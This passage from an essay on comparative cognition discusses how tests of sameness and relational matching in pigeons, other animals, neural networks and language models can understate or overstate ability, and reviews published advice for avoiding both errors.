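Transfer tests use new stimuli, which pigeons tend to fear. According to Zentall, pigeons' matching accuracy usually drops substantially when new stimuli first appear, and the novelty itself could be the cause. A frightened bird that knows the rule can therefore score the same as one that has only memorised its training items.

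Testing with familiar colours in unfamiliar combinations avoids this problem. *Sameness May Be a Natural Concept That Does Not Require Learning* used this test with seven pigeons that had learned to match and eight that had learned to mismatch. But without new stimuli, the test can't show that a rule extends to them. Results from 15 birds and a few colours can show that the birds noticed which option matched, but they are weak support for the claim in the title.

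### Twenty pecks

Other failures come from how the subject was trained. Wright's *Learning Strategies in Matching to Sample* describes pigeons that learned to match three cartoons: a duck, an apple and some grapes. The cartoons can form 12 displays, and each bird trained on only six of them. Different groups had to peck the sample 0, 1, 10 or 20 times before choosing. Wright then tested the birds on the other six displays and on 50 trials with new cartoons, none of which appeared twice.

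Birds that pecked the sample once or not at all showed little or no transfer to new cartoons. They also did badly on the untrained displays, which contained only familiar cartoons, so fear of novelty can't explain their failure. They had apparently memorised each display as a single pattern. When Wright turned the duck upside down, birds that had learned this way fell to chance accuracy, while birds that had pecked 20 times had no difficulty.

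In the second of Wright's two experiments, birds that pecked 10 times scored 66% on new cartoons and 78% on the training displays. Birds that pecked 20 times scored 80% on new cartoons, as high as their score on the training displays. Wright suggests that repeated pecking drew attention to the sample as a separate object, and so made it easier to notice that one option matched it.

The low scores correctly indicated that the birds that had pecked once had not learned to match by comparing. But it was a mistake to conclude from similar results that pigeons could not learn to do so. Fear of novelty also need not lower scores much, since the successful birds had trained with only three cartoons.

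Training with more pecks does not always improve transfer. Wright trained two more birds with 40 pecks, and they scored 70% and 66% on new cartoons. A similar experiment in 2008 found no systematic difference between 1 peck and 20. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* describes pigeons that failed to transfer after training with 20 pecks and two stimuli. Two stimuli form four displays, which are easy to memorise. The pigeons that did as well as the monkeys trained with a third stimulus, while the monkeys needed only two stimuli and one peck.

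A large training set can produce the same result with fewer pecks, but more slowly. Wright describes an earlier experiment in which one group of pigeons trained with two cartoons and another with 152. The first group learned the task in 25 sessions on average but did no better than chance on new cartoons. The second took 360 sessions and scored 80% on both familiar and new cartoons.

### How many adjustments are fair?

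In 1965, the psychologist M. E. Bitterman used the term "contextual variable" for a factor other than cognitive ability that makes one species do worse than another, such as the senses a task requires or how hungry the animals are. Zentall gives the example of rats given a series of problems like Harlow's. After 78 problems with three-dimensional objects, the rats were correct on only about 75% of trials 2–10 of each problem. When other researchers used smells instead, rats improved much faster and rivalled monkeys.

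Bitterman also saw that a defender of this idea can always blame a failure on a contextual variable that the experimenters have not yet adjusted, because nobody can list them all. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* replies that some explanations are much more plausible than others, and proposes that animals differ mainly in how much adjustment they need. On this view, an experimenter should report the extra pecks and the third stimulus as part of the result, along with the transfer score.

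Adjusting a test can also turn a false negative into a false positive. Zentall describes pigeons that had to find the odd one out among three coloured stimuli. They improved from chance (33%) to about 50% by favouring one colour, then learned little more. They learned rapidly with five stimuli and very quickly with 25, where a random peck would be right only 4% of the time. The odd colour stands out from a uniform background, so a bird can find it without judging any two stimuli "different". Large displays also helped pigeons in the same-different task, where the birds turned out to be judging variability.

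### The early verdict on convolutional networks

A similar reversal happened with networks. In 2018, Kim, Ricci and Serre reported that convolutional networks with up to six layers did well on the spatial puzzles in the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test but poorly on the same-different ones. A network with an attention mechanism had no such difficulty on a related set of pictures. They concluded that feedback, in which later stages of processing influence earlier ones, was probably important for abstract visual reasoning. Other researchers cited the work as showing that networks without feedback could not learn same-different.

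*Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) reports that a ResNet-50, which has no feedback, reached high accuracy on all 23 puzzles after being pretrained on ImageNet. Funke and colleagues used 28,000 pictures where Kim, Ricci and Serre had used a million, so the high accuracy did not come from more training data. Feedback may have helped the smaller networks, but the result shows that it isn't necessary.

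The new network differed from the old ones in both depth and pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more. Pretraining was probably important, since Tartaglini and colleagues' ResNet-50 stayed at chance when trained from scratch, though on fewer pictures. Depth is not essential, since Gupta and colleagues' small networks learned to tell same from different through meta-learning.

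With only 1,000 training pictures, ResNet-50 still did worse on same-different puzzles than on spatial ones. Funke and colleagues warn against treating this as a difference between networks and people, because people bring a lifetime of visual experience to the task. Their study corrected the claim that such networks could not learn the puzzles, but it did not show that what the networks learned would transfer to unfamiliar shapes.

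Another experiment by Funke and colleagues shows how the choice of stimuli can favour one kind of subject. In earlier work, researchers had cropped or blurred photographs until most people could no longer recognise the object. The final reduction lowered the share of people who recognised it by 0.71 on average, while the drop for machine vision algorithms was 0.14. Funke and colleagues repeated the procedure using a network's own recognition to choose the crops, and the network's drop was 0.99. The same problem could affect a test of sameness if the experimenter chose "different" pairs because people find them hard to tell apart.

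### Side demands

Millière and Rathkopf call the habit of treating every failure as a lack of competence "auxiliary oversight", because it overlooks demands that are not part of the ability being tested. Understanding the instructions is one such demand. In a study of sentences with nested clauses, people matched verbs to distant subjects better than language models did, but the people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When Andrew Lampinen gave models a few examples in the prompt, they did as well as people or better.

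A model may also fail a test because of how the question is asked. Hu and Frank asked language models which of two sentences was better English, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also measured which sentence each model gave a higher probability, without asking it anything. Measuring probabilities often gave better results because the model did not have to judge grammar explicitly. An experimenter could test relational matching similarly, by comparing the probabilities of two full descriptions instead of asking for "A" or "B", since some models tend to answer "A" whatever the pictures show.

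A model may also need more computation than the test allows. In Minegishi and colleagues' task, some models made many more relational choices when they reasoned in writing. Extra computation can also help without written reasoning. Millière and Rathkopf describe a model that can repeat an internal processing step before it answers. It had to complete a sentence by naming what was "too big" when someone put glow sticks in jars and had to get larger jars. The model favoured "jars" after few repetitions and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more.

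Finally, a network can fail a test because one process interferes with another. Small transformers trained on clock arithmetic developed a general procedure while they were still using memorised answers, and their scores on new problems stayed low until later training removed them. The same may be true of Wright's birds that pecked 10 times, which seemed to have learned partly by comparing and partly by memorising displays.

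Millière and Rathkopf give the example of relational tests that use a permuted alphabet. They favour the explanation, which is disputed, that systems failed these tests because they had trouble counting. People also have to keep track of steps through the alphabet, but they can look back at it.

The image version of ConceptARC is a clearer example, because models that had found the intended rule sometimes misread the grid's size. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* treats such cases as competence without performance.

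To decide what counts as a side demand, Millière and Rathkopf ask whether the failure comes from parts of the system that also explain its successes. Reading the size of a grid is a side demand because it plays no role in judging whether two shapes match. But a network that misses a four-pixel difference between two rectangles has failed at the comparison itself, unless software shrank the picture and removed the difference before it reached the network.

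### Strategies that are not human

The other bias Millière and Rathkopf describe, "mechanistic chauvinism", is the assumption that a strategy substantially different from the human one can't be general. It can affect how we judge even systems that perform well. They argue that a network with a reliable procedure for adding any two numbers can add, even if people use a different procedure. A network that looks up memorised sums can't add, because it has no answer for a new sum.

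In transitive inference, a network might choose B over D by comparing two learned ranks instead of reasoning from B to C and from C to D. Accurate ranks always give the right order, and people seem to use something similar when they have learned an order from feedback. So the use of ranks may not be a good reason to deny that the network grasps the relation.

It is fair to reject a strategy that works only for the training items. Rane and colleagues, in *Position*, describe chimpanzees that scored over 90% on a match-to-sample task. Further controls showed that the animals had learned 17 separate rules about which option to choose after which sample. These rules were enough for the task but did not cover new samples.

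### All or none, or a matter of degree?

Whether a failure is a false negative also depends on what counts as having the concept. In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued that many animals can respond to perceptual relations, such as how alike two things look, but only humans reason about higher-order relations, which depend on the role each thing plays.

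Two crows matched pairs without training on the task, which seems to contradict this. Defenders of the divide can reply that the crows may have made a perceptual judgement by picking the pair that looked as uniform as the sample.

Geiger and colleagues raise a different challenge. They reused a network that judged single pairs to compare pairs with each other, so the higher-order step needed no new kind of comparison. But they connected the copies of the network by hand, and applying a judgement to the results of earlier judgements may be what Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli think animals can't do. Lepori and colleagues' pretrained transformer learned the whole task from labelled pictures, which shows that a network doesn't need hand-built connections.

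Geiger and colleagues favour a graded view, drawn from recent research on animals. They point out that if success at a same-different task required a symbol for "same", newborn babies and bees would need one too, and the symbol theory would not explain why some tasks are so much harder than others. Animals' transfer depends on how varied their training was, often requires thousands of trials and is rarely perfect. They think this looks more like the gradual learning of a neural network than like having a symbol.

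The four birds that pecked 10 times fit this view. They scored 60%, 66%, 68% and 70% on new cartoons, so the group's average did not come from some birds having the concept and others lacking it. However, a bird that applied a perfect rule on 32% of trials and guessed on the rest would also score 66%. With only 50 trials per bird, 60% is not clearly above chance.

The CLIP transformer that Lepori and colleagues studied is a less clear case. It could compare only a limited range of colours and shapes, even though its single directions for "same" and "different" look like clear-cut categories.

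These results suggest that "graded" covers two separate claims. The first is that a relation can apply to a wider or narrower range of items. There is strong evidence for this in both animals and networks. The second is that the judgement itself is a matter of degree, as in the pigeons that responded to entropy. A system could make clear-cut judgements within a narrow range, and a test outside that range would provide little evidence about how it judges items within it.

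### Published advice on both errors

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz argue in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* that AI researchers should adopt the methods of comparative cognition because tests designed for people can both overstate and understate what other systems can do. As an example of understatement, they describe a task in which an experimenter hides a reward in a container, moves the container out of sight, leaves the reward there and shows a dog the empty container. Dogs often failed to find the reward, which suggested that they could not keep track of hidden objects. Later research found that the container had distracted them, and several other tests suggested that they had the ability.

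Their example from AI is arithmetic with large numbers. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single token. This makes it hard to line up the digits of two long numbers. Grouping digits into tokens from right to left can greatly improve the models' answers. In both examples, the evidence against the negative conclusion is that researchers identified a specific obstacle and saw better results once they removed it or used a different test.

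Rane and colleagues consider the objection that language models differ too much from animals for such methods to be useful, and reply that the methods already work across very different animals. They propose five principles for evaluating models, and Melanie Mitchell proposes six. Neither list is sorted by type of error, so the last column is an interpretation.

| Rane and colleagues | Mitchell | Mainly guards against |
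|---|---|---|
| Design controls with an adversarial attitude | Doubt hypotheses, including your own, and test alternatives | False positives |
| Check that success survives changes to the stimuli | Create new variations of the stimuli or questions | False positives |
| Study the types of failure | Study the types of failure and value negative results | Both |
| Distinguish behaviour from mechanism | Investigate the mechanism | Both |
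| Adapt the test to the subject | Distinguish performance from competence | False negatives |
| – | Beware of your tendency to see human traits in other systems | False positives |

As an example of varying the stimuli, Rane and colleagues describe an experiment that tested whether macaques could judge the number of items in a picture. More items usually cover a larger area, so the experimenters kept the total area constant. This made the items smaller as their number rose, which gave the monkeys another cue. The experimenters eventually used seven sets of stimuli to rule out reliance on such cues.

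Some researchers recommend the word "functional" for describing behaviour without making claims about the mechanism behind it. Adult meerkats give their young injured prey to practise on. Researchers can call this functional teaching without claiming that the adults know what the young have yet to learn. They could likewise say that a network has "functional" sameness if it passes every available test of sameness but nobody yet knows how it works.

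Rane and colleagues also endorse Morgan's Canon, the rule that researchers should not credit an animal with a higher mental process if a lower one would explain its behaviour. This rule is useful when a subject succeeds, but when the subject fails, the same preference for simple explanations can make a missing ability seem more likely than an obstacle in the test. Millière and Rathkopf see a similar imbalance in research on language models, where people often question whether success shows competence but rarely whether failure shows a lack of it.

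Mitchell describes a dispute in which researchers raised both kinds of doubt. A 2007 study reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012, other researchers found that babies' choices depended on whether the climbing puppet bounced. The original study's first author replied that small changes in the new puppet shows might have hidden the climber's goal. In 2024, a replication by 37 laboratories found no significant preference.

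Rane and colleagues' fifth principle is that a study should challenge the researcher's theory without putting the subject at a disadvantage. Their own trial-by-trial test may have disadvantaged GPT-4o, because the feedback alone did not reveal that the words had an order. An experimenter could check by telling the model that the words have an order and repeating the test. If the model then did well on the new pairs, its original score would have reflected missing instructions more than an inability to infer the order.
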